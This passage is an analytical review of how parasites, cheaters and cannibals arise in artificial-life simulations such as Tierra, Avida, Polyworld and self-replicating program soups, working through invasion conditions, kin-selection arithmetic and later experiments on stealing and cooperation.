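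If a mutation rate makes nine solutions worse by 1 point each and one solution better by 5 points, the average change is −0.4, so not mutating looks better. Judged by its best result, the same rate scores +5, while not mutating scores zero. In several test problems, this method kept mutation rates close to those chosen by a procedure that needed much more computation because it tried out different rates for 100 generations ahead and picked the best.

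## Why does selection for copying favour parasites and cannibals?

Clune's competitions in Avida favoured a type that could never improve, because it made fewer defective offspring straight away. Selection in Tierra and Polyworld also acted on immediate reproduction, regardless of later effects. An organism that saves effort by using what others have made will spread if the saving lets it reproduce faster, whatever happens to the others later. The saving needed depends partly on how often the organism can find others to exploit.

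### When can a rare parasite spread?

Biologists often study a new type by imagining a few individuals of that type in a population that another type dominates. If the new type multiplies while still rare, it can invade.

Suppose hosts fill a memory like Tierra's, and each tries to copy itself at a rate *r*. A parasite copies itself at a rate *s* when a host is in reach, which happens with probability *h*, and not at all otherwise. Both types die at the same rate *d*. Both also need free space, so only a fraction *F* of their attempts succeed. Each type then grows at the following rate per organism:

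hosts: *rF* − *d*

parasites: *shF* − *d*

While parasites are rare, the hosts' births balance their deaths, so *rF* = *d* and therefore *F* = *d*/*r*. With this value of *F*, the parasites grow at a rate of

*d*(*sh*/*r* − 1)

This is positive when *sh* is greater than *r*. So a parasite can invade if it copies itself twice as fast as a host and finds a host more than half the time. The condition doesn't account for harm to the hosts, or for what happens to the parasites if hosts run out.

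In Tierra, copying time is roughly proportional to length. If every program gets equal turns, a 45-instruction parasite copies itself about 80/45, or 1.78, times as fast as the 80-instruction ancestor. It can invade if *h* is above 45/80, or about 0.56. (Ray's step counts, which include the work of measuring and claiming memory, put the threshold slightly higher, at 0.58.)

Parasites in a soup full of hosts should easily exceed this threshold. Ray's soup held about 375 adult hosts in 60,000 instructions, or one copying procedure per 160 instructions. A parasite that can search 200 instructions in each direction has 2.5 procedures in range on average. If hosts are randomly placed, the chance that at least one is in range is 1 − e<sup>−2.5</sup>, or 92%. If the parasite can search 400 instructions in each direction, the chance is over 99%.

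By the same calculation, the parasites' advantage should end when about 124 hosts remain, or 62 with the longer search limit, because the chance of finding a host then falls to 0.56. With fewer hosts than that, parasites reproduce more slowly than hosts. *ECOLOGY* calls the relationship "density dependent" for this reason, and the two populations can therefore rise and fall in cycles.

### Does this match what Ray saw?

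The slicer, which shares out processor time, can give longer programs longer turns. If turn length is proportional to program length raised to the power *p*, the parasite's speed relative to the ancestor is (80/45)<sup>1−*p*</sup>.

| Slicer power *p* | Parasite's relative speed | Chance of finding a host must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal turns) | 1.78 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
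| 1 (proportional turns) | 1.00 | 1 (impossible) |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 1.06 (impossible) |

In *Macro-Evolution*, Ray (1995) observed "a proliferation of small parasites" when the slicer favoured short programs, as the calculation predicts. He mentions none in his runs with proportional turns, or in those that favoured long programs. The runs with proportional turns are a fairly good test, because he let programs search up to 10,000 instructions away. Nearly every parasite could have found a host within that distance, so a failure to spread would need another explanation.

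But Ray did not say that he looked for parasites in those runs and found none. He mostly tracked program lengths, and he studied relationships between organisms only under settings that favoured short programs. His reports are consistent with the calculation, but they do not confirm it for proportional turns.

*Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) also attributes Tierra's parasites to the advantage of short programs, and describes the use of a neighbour's code as a way for a program to become shorter. This explains the spread of parasites better than their origin, since a measuring error caused the first ones to lose their copying code.

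Removing the advantage of short programs caused a different problem. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish ran Tierra with turns proportional to program length raised to a power from 0.9 to 1. At a power of 1, programs quickly grew until a single one filled more than half the memory, leaving no room for a copy, and the run ended.

One possible reason is that long programs have a slight advantage when turns are proportional to length, because the program with the fewest steps per instruction then reproduces fastest. By Ray's step counts, the ancestor spends about ten steps copying each instruction and 39 in total on everything else, which comes to 10.5 steps per instruction. A 400-instruction program with the same 39 extra steps would need only 10.1. The 45-instruction parasite needs 10.9, so it is about 4% slower than the ancestor even with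 a host always in reach. This advantage does not explain why Ray's programs settled at a few hundred instructions while Standish's kept growing.

### What the calculation leaves out

The reaper kills parasites sooner when they fail to find a host, so parasites and hosts do not die at the same rate. If parasites died 20% faster than hosts, *h* would have to exceed 0.68 instead of 0.56. But a parasite needs a free block of only 45 instructions, which may be easier to find than the 80 a host needs.

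A parasite can also die out by chance. If deaths were random, a single parasite with a 95% chance of finding a host would still leave no lasting lineage about 59% of the time. The reaper kills mainly old organisms, so the true figure is probably lower, but a parasite may have to arise more than once before it spreads.

The calculation also covers only the start of an invasion, so it cannot predict whether the hosts will evolve resistance or a hyper-parasite will appear.

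### Parasites of self-copying molecules

Biologists had met the same problem in theories about the origin of life. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen tried to explain how early molecules could have stored enough information to build accurate copying machinery. Without enzymes, copying errors would have limited them to about 100 chemical units, which is probably too short to encode that machinery. Eigen proposed the hypercycle, a ring of short molecules in which each one helps the next to replicate and the last helps the first.

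The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith objected in 1979 that helping another molecule replicate is altruistic, so selection would not maintain it. He also pointed out that selection favours parasites of the ring, as Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016) recount in *Hypercycle*.

The equations in their review make it possible to see when he was right. Suppose that molecule A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. A mutant of B accepts help from A but gives none to C. If *a* is the concentration of A, the two compete as follows:

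growth rate of B = *k*<sub>B</sub>*a* − losses

growth rate of the mutant = *k*<sub>M</sub>*a* − losses

Each *k* measures how well a molecule uses A's help. Losses are the same for B and the mutant, so the mutant gains on B whenever *k*<sub>M</sub> is greater than *k*<sub>B</sub>. B's help to C doesn't affect this competition, because the extra A it eventually produces helps both B and the mutant.

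Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster thought the ring's accelerating growth would protect it from parasites. It does protect against a mutant that is worse than B at using A's help, but a mutant that is better at using it replaces B. Nothing then helps C, and the ring breaks. *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system* describes another danger, "short circuit" parasites, which help a molecule further round the ring and so cut out the molecules in between.

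### Are parasites inevitable?

In *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) make a more general argument using a hypothetical replicator with two parts: the code for a copying machine and a tag that marks what the machine should copy. A deletion that removes some of the code but leaves the tag intact produces a parasite, which the machine copies faster because it is shorter.

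A replicator could prevent this if the tag covered its whole genome, because any deletion would then also destroy the tag. But checking a long tag takes longer than a short one, so when no parasites are around, variants with shorter tags replicate faster and take over. Parasites can then arise again. Tierra's hosts had even less protection, because their copying procedure copied whatever the registers pointed to without checking a tag.

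Koonin and colleagues also model a defence of strength *e*, which divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + *e*. The defence also slows the host, dividing its copying rate by 1 + *αe*, where *α* measures the cost. If both types decay at the same rate, the defence keeps out a parasite that copies *q* times as fast as the host only if

(1 + *e*)/(1 + *αe*) > *q*

When a parasite copies 1.78 times as fast as its host, as in Tierra with equal turns, the defence the host needs depends heavily on *α*. If *α* is 0.1, a defence that slows the host's copying by about 9% is enough. If *α* is 0.5, the defence has to slow it by 78%. Above about 0.56, no defence is strong enough.

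The chance of finding a host does not appear in this condition, because here a host also needs another host to copy it. When hosts become scarce, both types suffer equally and the parasites keep their advantage. In a well-mixed population, they go on spreading until too few hosts remain to copy anything, and both types die out. Tierra's hosts carry their own copying code and can reproduce alone, which lets them recover when parasites run short of hosts. (Spatial structure can also save the hosts, even in systems like Eigen's.)

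In a reviewer's report published with the paper, Eric van Nimwegen accepted the evolutionary reasoning but rejected the attempt to base it on thermodynamics. Koonin and colleagues had argued that every defence must put its owner at some disadvantage, because erasing information uses energy. Van Nimwegen replied that replicators use energy all the time, and that selection has no general tendency to minimise that use. The evolutionary argument does not need the physics, though, because it only requires a defence to slow its owner a little, for example by adding instructions to a program.

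Van Nimwegen also suggested that well-defended hosts might persist alongside poorly defended ones that support parasites. The three researchers saw no evidence of such a mixture, but it seems plausible because parasites living on the poorly defended hosts would keep the defence worthwhile. Some hosts could then stay free of parasites, even if the population as a whole never did.

In Tierra, exploiters returned after the hyper-parasites had wiped out the parasites, which supports the conclusion. It is weaker support for the proposed mechanism, because these exploiters took advantage of cooperation between the social programs rather than the loss of a defence that takes resources to maintain.

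Calling parasites "inevitable" is also too strong, because the argument holds only if a copying machine will work on other replicators. In Avida, it normally won't. The argument does show why parasites are hard to avoid in systems where replicators share copying machinery.

### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues saw real molecules lose code that they no longer needed. They put RNA from a virus that infects bacteria into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the raw materials. As they repeatedly moved a small sample into a fresh tube, the RNA became shorter and shorter.

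Inside a bacterium, the virus needs its RNA to encode proteins, including part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In the test tube, the experimenters supplied the enzyme, so an RNA molecule that lost those instructions could still replicate. Shorter molecules took less time to copy and left more copies in each sample. According to Koonin and colleagues, the experiments ended with molecules that consisted of little more than the tag the enzyme recognises. They base their account of how parasites arise on this result, and point out that viroids, tiny RNAs that cause disease in plants, replicate in much the same way.

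The experiment is a better parallel for the loss of copying code than for the struggle between hosts and parasites. Neither the original RNA nor the shorter molecules could make the copying enzyme in the tube, so both depended equally on the experimenters, who kept adding fresh enzyme. The short molecules could therefore take over and still be copied. In Tierra, parasites that replaced their hosts lost their only source of copying code.

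### When does eating relatives pay?

Unlike Tierra's parasites, which leave the host's code intact, cannibals destroy their victims. Selection favours eating a stranger if its body provides more energy than the attacker uses to kill and eat it, and if the fight is not too risky for the attacker. It favours eating a relative less, because the victim carries many of the same genes.

A rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 gives a way to weigh this cost. A gene for eating relatives can spread if

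*B* > *kV*

Here *B* is the number of extra children the meal lets the cannibal have, *V* is the number the victim would have had, and *k* is their relatedness. When the population is steady and each child has two parents, the average newborn has two children.

| Victim | Relatedness *k* | The meal must allow more than |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated creature | 0 | 0 extra children |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.25 |
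| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Full sibling or own child | 1/2 | 1 |

A parent therefore gains from eating a child only if the meal lets the parent have more than one replacement child. The threshold is lower if the victim had poor prospects. If a newborn in a crowded colony would have only half a child on average, a parent would gain from eating it whenever the meal allowed more than 0.25 extra children.

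Polyworld's rules for energy at birth made a large difference here. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that each parent uses 25 units of energy between births and 2 on mating, or 27 per child. Two parents kill a newborn whose body provides 95 units, use 6 units doing so, and share the remaining 89 equally. Each gets 44.5 units, enough for about 1.6 more children, so each parent gains more energy from eating the child than it used to produce it.

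When each parent also has to give its child 50 units, each uses 77 units to produce a child, and the same meal provides enough energy for only about 0.6 more children. Parents that share the body no longer recover the energy they used to produce the child. A parent that ate the whole body could still come out slightly ahead, with enough energy for nearly 1.2 children.

In an inbred colony, even distant relatives share many genes. This does not necessarily make selection act more strongly against eating them, because the creatures that would replace the victim carry much the same genes. Polyworld's population limit could also favour killing, since each death in a full world made room for a birth, possibly of the killer's own child.

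Selection could therefore have tolerated, or even favoured, eating close relatives once Yaeger's creatures were living together. This doesn't mean that cannibalism was the main reason the colonies formed, because they formed even when bodies were inedible.

### Was this "unconstrained optimisation"?

Describing these worlds as "unconstrained optimisation" is misleading because it wrongly implies both that nothing limited evolution and that reproduction was its goal.

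The worlds had many constraints, such as Tierra's limits on writing and searching and Polyworld's energy costs. Ray's statement in his 1991 paper that his approach "does not have such constraints" referred to predefined genes and fitness functions.

Parasites and cannibals exploited actions that the rules did not cover. Ray protected programs from being overwritten, but let their neighbours run their code without penalty. Yaeger made creatures use energy to move and think, but did not make parents supply their children's energy. Stricter rules for other actions, such as making turning use more energy, would not have closed either gap.

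Implicit selection can act as optimisation, steadily improving some fixed quantity. When Tierra's programs compete only on how many steps they need to copy themselves, shorter and more efficient programs win and the average number of steps falls. But no fixed quantity need keep improving when a program's success depends on which other programs are present.

*Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* describes a case from the chemistry of early life. Each copying event needs two molecules, a template and a catalyst that copies it. If a molecule can do only one of these jobs at a time, the rate at which it is copied is the share of time it spends as a template multiplied by the share of time the molecules around it spend as catalysts.

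If every molecule divides its time equally, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A mutant that spends 60% of its time as a template is copied at a rate of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so it spreads. Once every molecule is like it, the rate falls to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The table shows a series of such mutants, each invading a population of the previous type.

| Time spent as a template | Copying rate while rare | Copying rate once universal |
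|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Every mutant copies faster than the type it replaces, yet the population's copying rate falls with each replacement. If molecules decay at a rate of 0.15, the last mutant still takes over, and the population then dies out. Selection has not maximised the population's copying rate, the number of molecules or their chances of survival.

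Tierra's parasites are less destructive, but their advantage does not last either. If hosts and parasites settle at steady numbers and die at the same rate, *sh* must equal *r*. Parasites are common by then, but the average parasite reproduces no faster than a host, and hosts reproduce no faster than they did before the invasion.

Sometimes the types cannot be ranked. The 45-instruction parasite can invade the ancestor, and the hyper-parasite 0080gai drives out parasites. Without parasites, the ancestor might beat 0080gai, which uses extra steps to measure itself after every copy. Ray reported no such contest, but if the ancestor would win it, each of the three types loses to one of the others, and no single score could rise with every replacement.

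In Ray's phrase, the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". This is shorthand for how each new type changes which traits help the others to reproduce; neither Ray nor his programs ever wrote such a function. Read that way, the phrase is more accurate than "optimisation".

### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For instance, a school that rewards teachers for exam results may get better results without educating its pupils better. The law applies only where a measure stands for a goal and there is some pressure to raise the measure.

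Sims's falling towers fit it well, because he measured walking by average speed. Krcah's somersaulting poles also fit, because he measured jumping by the height of the foot.

Tierra's parasites do not fit, because Ray measured nothing to decide which programs would reproduce. Even if copying was his stand-in for interesting behaviour, the parasites were a success, since they were the kind of thing he hoped for. Yaeger's colonies are a closer case. He hoped survival and mating would lead to intelligent behaviour, and for a while they led to creatures that hardly moved. Still, those creatures did survive and reproduce, which was all the simulation required, so there was no misleading score of how well they were doing.

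One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the experimenter stopped measuring. Without Sims's speed score, a falling tower would have no advantage over a creature that lay still, but Tierra's parasites would spread just as well if Ray never measured them.

In Avida, Ofria used a test of replication speed to decide which mutants to delete, and the test then stopped being a good measure of that speed. The pressure to replicate quickly came from competition for space, which he did not score.

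A score defined by the experimenter can also depend on which other creatures are present. In Sims's contests for the cube, a creature's score depended on where its opponent finished, so a strategy that won against one population could lose against the next. Goodhart's law would apply to these contests only if creatures scored well without doing what Sims wanted.

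## Do exploiters appear when no one writes the first replicator?

Every parasite in Tierra descended from a program Ray wrote, and Avida's organisms also had a hand-written ancestor. Ray's program contained a copying procedure that its neighbours could run, so he may have supplied the weakness that parasites exploited. One way to check is to start with random numbers or random code and wait for something to copy itself.

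### Barricelli's number patterns

Nils Aall Barricelli ran a simulation without a hand-written replicator in 1953, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It used a row of up to 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the simulation and explains its rules. In each generation, a number copies itself to a cell as many places away as its own value, so a 3 in cell 10 copies itself into cell 13. If cell 13 already held a −1, the 3 also copies itself one place to the left of its original position, into cell 9. When different numbers land on the same cell, a collision rule determines what appears there. The simplest rule leaves the cell empty.

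A number on its own moves along the row but does not multiply. It makes a second copy only when it lands on another number, so reproduction depended on other numbers from the start. Groups of numbers that enabled one another to copy spread through the row, and Barricelli called them "symbioorganisms".

He also reported parasites, patterns that could replicate only beside a host pattern. The host sometimes survived and sometimes died. This matches the definition of a parasite that Ray's tests later relied on, but Barricelli's evidence is much weaker. According to Ashford and colleagues, he lacked the resources to verify such claims rigorously. In their own version, built at a workshop, scattered numbers also organised themselves into repeating patterns. But they counted numbers and collisions without following individual patterns, so they did not test whether parasites appear.

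In many of Barricelli's larger worlds, one simple pattern also took over and repeated itself, an outcome he called "organized homogeneity". He claimed to have prevented this by using different collision rules in different parts of the row, or by exchanging segments between several worlds.

### Random programs that rewrite one another

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google used programs instead of numbers in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a digital primordial soup with 131,072 "tapes" of 64 random bytes each. The computer read each tape as a program in a variant of Brainfuck, a language with only a handful of instructions. Antikythera's *Origins*, an online chapter from a book by Agüera y Arcas, describes a version in which only 7 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions and the computer skips the rest. A random tape in that version starts with fewer than two instructions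 on average.

The tapes interact as follows:

1. The computer picks two tapes at random and joins them end to end.
2. It runs the joined tape as a single program of 128 bytes. The program can change any byte in either half, including its own instructions.
3. When the program stops or reaches a time limit, the computer cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup.
4. Now and then, the computer also changes a byte at random.

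None of these steps copies a program or gives it a score. A self-replicator arises when the code in one half happens to copy that half over the other.

In 40% of runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction. Without random changes to the bytes, they took over in about half the runs, so the programs produced enough variation just by rewriting one another. Replicators took over by epoch 128 in only 3 runs in 1,000, compared with 22% of runs when the researchers planted a hand-written one.

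No replicators arose in the group's experiments with SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ can express any computation, so their absence counts against the suggestion in *Origins* that life needs little more than computation, some randomness and enough time. Replicators might have appeared in longer runs, but unless "enough time" is given a limit, no failed run could refute the suggestion.

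### Copying erases the partner

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe replication in the soup as a reaction:

*S* + *F* → 2*S*

Here *S* is the replicator and *F* is whatever was on its partner's tape. The number of tapes never changes, so each new copy of *S* destroys an *F*. Unlike in Tierra, where the reaper made room for new programs, a replicator in the soup makes room by erasing another program, even one that could also replicate.

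The rules provide no empty space to copy into, so this destruction is not an exploit. It can also harm the replicator. A replicator might contain a loop that copies the first half of a joined tape over the second. It copies itself when it comes first, but when it comes second, execution may run through its partner's code and reach the same loop, which then copies the partner over the replicator. This may be one reason a planted replicator so often failed to take over.

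The first replicators to succeed did not always last. In one run of the original experiments, zeros spread through the soup in what the researchers called "zero-poisoning", and a new family of replicators then took over. A loop in this language ends when it reads a zero, so a stray zero can stop a program from finishing its copy. The group also ran a soup of programs for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s, on a 200 × 200 grid. Waves of replicators spread across it, each displacing the last.

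*Origins* describes something closer to parasitism. A replicator rarely needs all 64 bytes, and the unused ones can come to hold code that copies itself separately, sometimes several times in one interaction. This code may wreck its host's copying loop, leave it alone, or protect it by making spare copies. Agüera y Arcas writes that such code tends overall to help its host, because code that disables its host also loses its own means of reproduction.

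The argument is persuasive for code that stays on one tape, but code that reaches a partner's tape before its host fails could still spread, as a fatal disease can. *Origins* does not report how many cases were harmful, neutral or helpful, so it is hard to tell how strong the tendency is.

### How surprising are the replicators?

Agüera y Arcas argues that ordinary mutation and selection could hardly have produced such complicated replicators from random text, and that a new soup has far too few random bytes to contain a working one. He thinks short pieces of code that made imperfect copies of themselves merged into larger replicators. He considers such mergers, which biologists call symbiogenesis, a more important source of novelty than random mutation.

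A later paper from the same group, co-written by Agüera y Arcas, casts doubt on much of this. In 2024 the researchers had noticed replicators only after these had taken over the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested each program directly in *BFF*. They ran it beside random bytes, ran the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and continued for five generations. They counted the program as a replicator if at least 48 of the 64 bytes were reliably preserved.

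They then compared the soup with a computer that simply generated random programs:

| Method | Average number of programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, using bytes as often as the soup writes them | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, about half of whose bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
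| The same, with the value 64 made more common | 94,000 |

(The value 64 helps because it is the distance between matching positions on two joined tapes.)

Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators. The strength of this conclusion depends on which random method is compared with the soup. The most successful ones used information about the language that was not built into the soup. When the researchers mutated tapes gradually, at rates similar to the soup's and with all byte values equally likely, they had to test between 200 million and 950 million programs to find a replicator. The soup was 40 to 190 times faster. Part of its advantage may be that it makes instructions more common, since random programs with the soup's mix of bytes quickly yielded replicators.

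Still, 29 million random programs would fill only about 220 soups of the size used in 2024, so a replicator could easily arise by chance. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs in Lisp by random search. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (2017) describes another precedent, Amoeba, a system inspired by Tierra that starts with random instructions and has no protection against overwriting.

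Knierim and colleagues also tested the role of mergers by cancelling any interaction that joined pieces of code into a string with too long a history of earlier mergers. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under the strictest of the ordinary limits, but they no longer took over the soup. Even with copying forbidden altogether, 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs.

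So mergers are not necessary for the first replicator to appear. It is less clear that they are necessary for a takeover, because a new replicator's first copy may have counted as a merger, and the rule would then have stopped that copy from reproducing. The authors still think recombination matters greatly in biology, but they no longer consider these soups a good model of it.

### Replicators that also solve problems

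Barricelli had once let two patterns competing for the same place play a simple game, and the winner could reproduce. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes a soup that also rewarded an ability unrelated to copying. It contained 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs, divided among 32 grids. Each grid had its own polynomial for the programs to calculate.

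Before a program could interact, the computer tested it alone on three inputs. A program that failed had a 30% chance of interacting. One that passed had a chance of up to 100%, which fell with each instruction it ran during the test. A program that passed still had to use its own code to copy itself over a partner. Partners were usually neighbours, but 5% of the time they came from anywhere in the population.

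Over a million epochs, programs that could both replicate and solve problems evolved from the random bytes. The first successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a chain of instructions that filled the whole tape. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could solve problems but could not copy themselves, and the number of solved problems fell.

A more compact type later replaced them. It used a Z80 instruction called LDIR, which copies a whole block of memory, so it needed only a few bytes for copying and had room for other code. The number of solved problems then recovered and kept rising. Because compact replicators survived mutations better, they also took over in runs without problems to solve, though more slowly. When the researchers removed LDIR and two related instructions, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time.

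The penalty for running instructions had a less expected effect. At the default setting, a program that used all 512 permitted instructions in the test had a 70% chance of interacting, while one that stopped after 50 had a 97% chance. Many programs evolved to halt once they had the answer. In a minority of simulations, they halted only during the test. One processor register held the test input, which was non-zero in 15 cases out of 16, but the register always held zero during an interaction. Programs that checked it could skip their copying code in the test and still run it during interactions.

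Ofria's organisms in Avida had also evolved to behave differently under test. The programs in this study, however, still solved the problem they were given, and Cicala and colleagues treat their behaviour as a sophisticated way of saving energy. The behaviour became more common as the penalty rose, but the correlation was weak (0.21). The study is good evidence that test-dependent behaviour can evolve without a hand-written ancestor.

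The population solved more of the hard problems when the computer copied programs automatically than when programs had to evolve their own means of copying. This was because automatic copying let programs use the whole tape for calculation and made their offspring exact copies.

### When did programs stop stealing?

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) started with 16,384 random Z80 programs and gave them a direct way to exploit one another. An added instruction called STEAL took energy from a partner but delivered only 80% of it to the program that used it. Each program received 24 units of energy per epoch, could store up to 255, and used one unit per instruction. Both partners ran at once, each on its own processor, and the one with more energy was more likely to run the next instruction.

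A program that steals 16 units gains 12.8. If both partners steal that amount, each ends up 3.2 units worse off than if neither had stolen. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each program does better by stealing, whether or not its partner steals. Evolutionary game theory usually predicts that stealing will win when partners meet at random and cannot remember past encounters.

Stealing stayed rare. Jha and colleagues call programs that replicate without stealing "cooperators", although these programs still reproduce by erasing their partners. In one encounter the paper traces, a cooperator with 200 units of energy met a thief with 157 that was built to steal repeatedly. On its first move, the cooperator overwrote the thief's first STEAL instruction. The thief stole once more and took the lead in energy, but the cooperator then copied itself over the thief's code.

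The researchers' main explanation is that thieves run out of energy before they can reproduce. Suppose two partners have only their 24 units of energy each, and a thief needs 11 instructions to copy itself, the length of the shortest hand-made replicator. If it steals 16 units with each instruction, the pair loses 1 + 3.2 units per instruction, or 46.2 in total, which is just within their 48. If it steals 32 units with each instruction, the total loss would be 81.4, so their energy runs out before the copy is finished.

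In one experiment, the researchers switched off mutation and introduced a few thieves and a few working replicators into a random soup. Thieves stayed below 20% of the population, and there was much less stealing when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16.

A larger set of runs fits the starvation explanation less well. Thieves made up 31% of the population when they stole 16 units at a time, 8% at 24, 23% at 32 and 30% at 64. Starvation alone would not explain why thieves became more common again at the highest amounts. Changing the share of stolen energy that was lost also made little difference, although the explanation depends on that loss.

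Jha and colleagues suggest that the timing of reproduction also matters. They tested this in a simpler model with 1,000 agents that always cooperate or always defect. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 units of energy and the cooperator loses 2. The agent with more energy is more likely to overwrite the other. If both start with 10 units and the model compares their energy after the encounter, the defector has 13.5 and the cooperator 8, so the defector wins 63% of the time. If the model compares their energy before the encounter, each wins half the time.

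Defectors took over the population with the later comparison, but cooperators took over with the earlier one, because pairs of cooperators built up energy for future encounters while pairs of defectors lost it. When the timing could evolve, cooperators won unless two defectors could both gain energy, and even then cooperators kept a substantial share. The surprise therefore depends partly on when the proceeds of stealing are assumed to count towards reproduction. Stealing is the expected winner if they count immediately, and much less so if they count only later.

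The full simulations were sensitive to other conditions. In two of them, the researchers added an instruction for giving energy away without loss and always let the richer partner run first.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal energy supply, random partners | Little stealing |
| Equal energy supply, neighbouring partners | Little stealing, more complex programs |
| Unequal energy supply, random partners | Simple programs with little energy |
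| Unequal energy supply, neighbouring partners | Complex programs that did not steal |
| Sharing possible, richer partner first, thefts of 16 units, active program pays for each instruction | Widespread stealing |
| The same, but the program whose memory is in use pays | Widespread sharing |

The last two rows differ only in which program spends energy to run an instruction, yet programs evolved to steal in one and to share in the other. *Tapes Together Strong* is therefore good evidence that programs can evolve to leave their partners' energy alone, but not that they generally will.

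Programs also cooperated on arithmetic when energy was scarce. A program received free energy only if its reserves fell below a set threshold, and programs solved fewer problems when a higher threshold made free energy more plentiful. Each could earn more by doing a calculation of its own or a joint sum, which added its number to its partner's. If both did the joint sum, each earned 6 shares, and if both worked alone, each earned 5. If only one did the joint sum, it earned 2 and its partner earned 7. Programs mostly evolved to do the joint sum, especially with neighbouring partners. But joint solutions fell sharply when programs could no longer read a partner's number directly and had to evolve a way to communicate it.

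The closest parallel to Tierra's parasites appeared when stealing was switched off. Each instruction used resources belonging to the program whose memory it ran in, and some programs evolved to move into their partner's half of the tape and do their copying from there, using the partner's resources. This happened almost entirely among neighbours. Jha and colleagues call the strategy "mutualistic", because the programs relied on one another, but also describe it as exploitation. Nobody had written the replicators or given them an instruction for using others' resources.

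## Which constraints and signals stopped unwanted strategies?

When Jha and colleagues switched off stealing, some programs still evolved a way to use their partners' resources. Repairs in the older simulations also varied in how much they left open:

| Repair | Gap it closed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Energy budget in Polyworld | Newborns brought energy from nowhere | Occasional cannibalism near the corners |
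| Settling time for Sims's walkers | Falling over earned points for speed | Some later contestants still fell onto the cube |
| More accurate physics for Sims's swimmers | Fast twitching created energy | Small energy errors, but no known exploit |
| Lineage tracking in Avida | Organisms behaved differently under test | No known exploit |

Yaeger, Sims and Ofria made these repairs only after seeing what had evolved. The last two rows are weak evidence that no exploit remained, because researchers often leave failed runs out of their papers.

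Other measures work more broadly. They limit how organisms can affect one another, so nobody has to foresee each particular exploit.

### Closing off other programs' code

Tierra's parasites could run their neighbours' code because a search for a pattern continued into the surrounding memory. Each Avida organism has its own memory and searches only there. Its program is also circular, so a pointer that passes the last instruction returns to the first. In Tierra, the pointer would have continued into the next program, as it did in the social programs and their cheaters.

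Avida's researchers later deliberately reintroduced parasites under set rules. According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, a host in Avida can never evolve into a parasite, or a parasite into a host. A parasite cannot earn processor time from the environment and has to use its host's. Its offspring land in random cells and survive only where they find a suitable host.

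The experimenters put these parasites there, so they are not an exploit. Adding them makes it possible to compare otherwise identical worlds with and without exploitation.

### Hosts that evolved alongside parasites

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used such parasites to test whether exploitation makes hosts more complex. A host got the resources it needed by performing any of nine logic functions, and difficult functions yielded no more than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host if both performed at least one of the same functions. It then took 80% of the host's processor time, so the host would need about five times as long to copy itself.

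The only logic operation in the organisms' language was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. The researchers measured a function's complexity by how many NAND operations it needs. NOT needs one and EQU needs five. The shortest program for EQU has nearly 20 instructions that must work together.

Each run started with a single host that could perform only NOT, and lasted about 8,000 generations at the first host's rate of reproduction. The world had room for 14,400 hosts. The researchers added 400 parasites near the start of 50 runs and none to another 50. Hosts evolved EQU in 17 of the runs with parasites and in none of the runs without them.

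Zaman and colleagues concluded that an arms race was not a sufficient explanation. Performing a harder function does not in itself protect a host, because a parasite that performs EQU can infect an EQU host as easily as a NOT parasite infects a NOT host. Hosts and parasites could have alternated between two easy functions indefinitely.

Parasites kept their old abilities, so a host gained little by returning to a function its ancestors had given up. Many parasites came to perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one, because each extra function exposed a host to more parasites. A host needed a function that few parasites could perform, which was usually a harder one because only NOT and NAND need a single operation.

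The researchers tested this explanation by removing the variety of parasites. They picked one host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then one parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. With only one parasite at a time, little stopped hosts from reusing old functions, and they became no more complex than hosts that had evolved alone.

A variety of parasites was not sufficient either. One experiment kept the mix of parasites fixed as it had been halfway through an earlier run. Another replayed the changes in the mix from the earlier run, whatever the new hosts did. In both, hosts became more complex than those without parasites, but less complex than those whose parasites could evolve in response to them.

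Zaman and colleagues' infection rule tied each host's vulnerability to its source of food, so a new function was a way to escape parasites. Parasites that could infect every host equally well would have given hosts no such reason to change functions.

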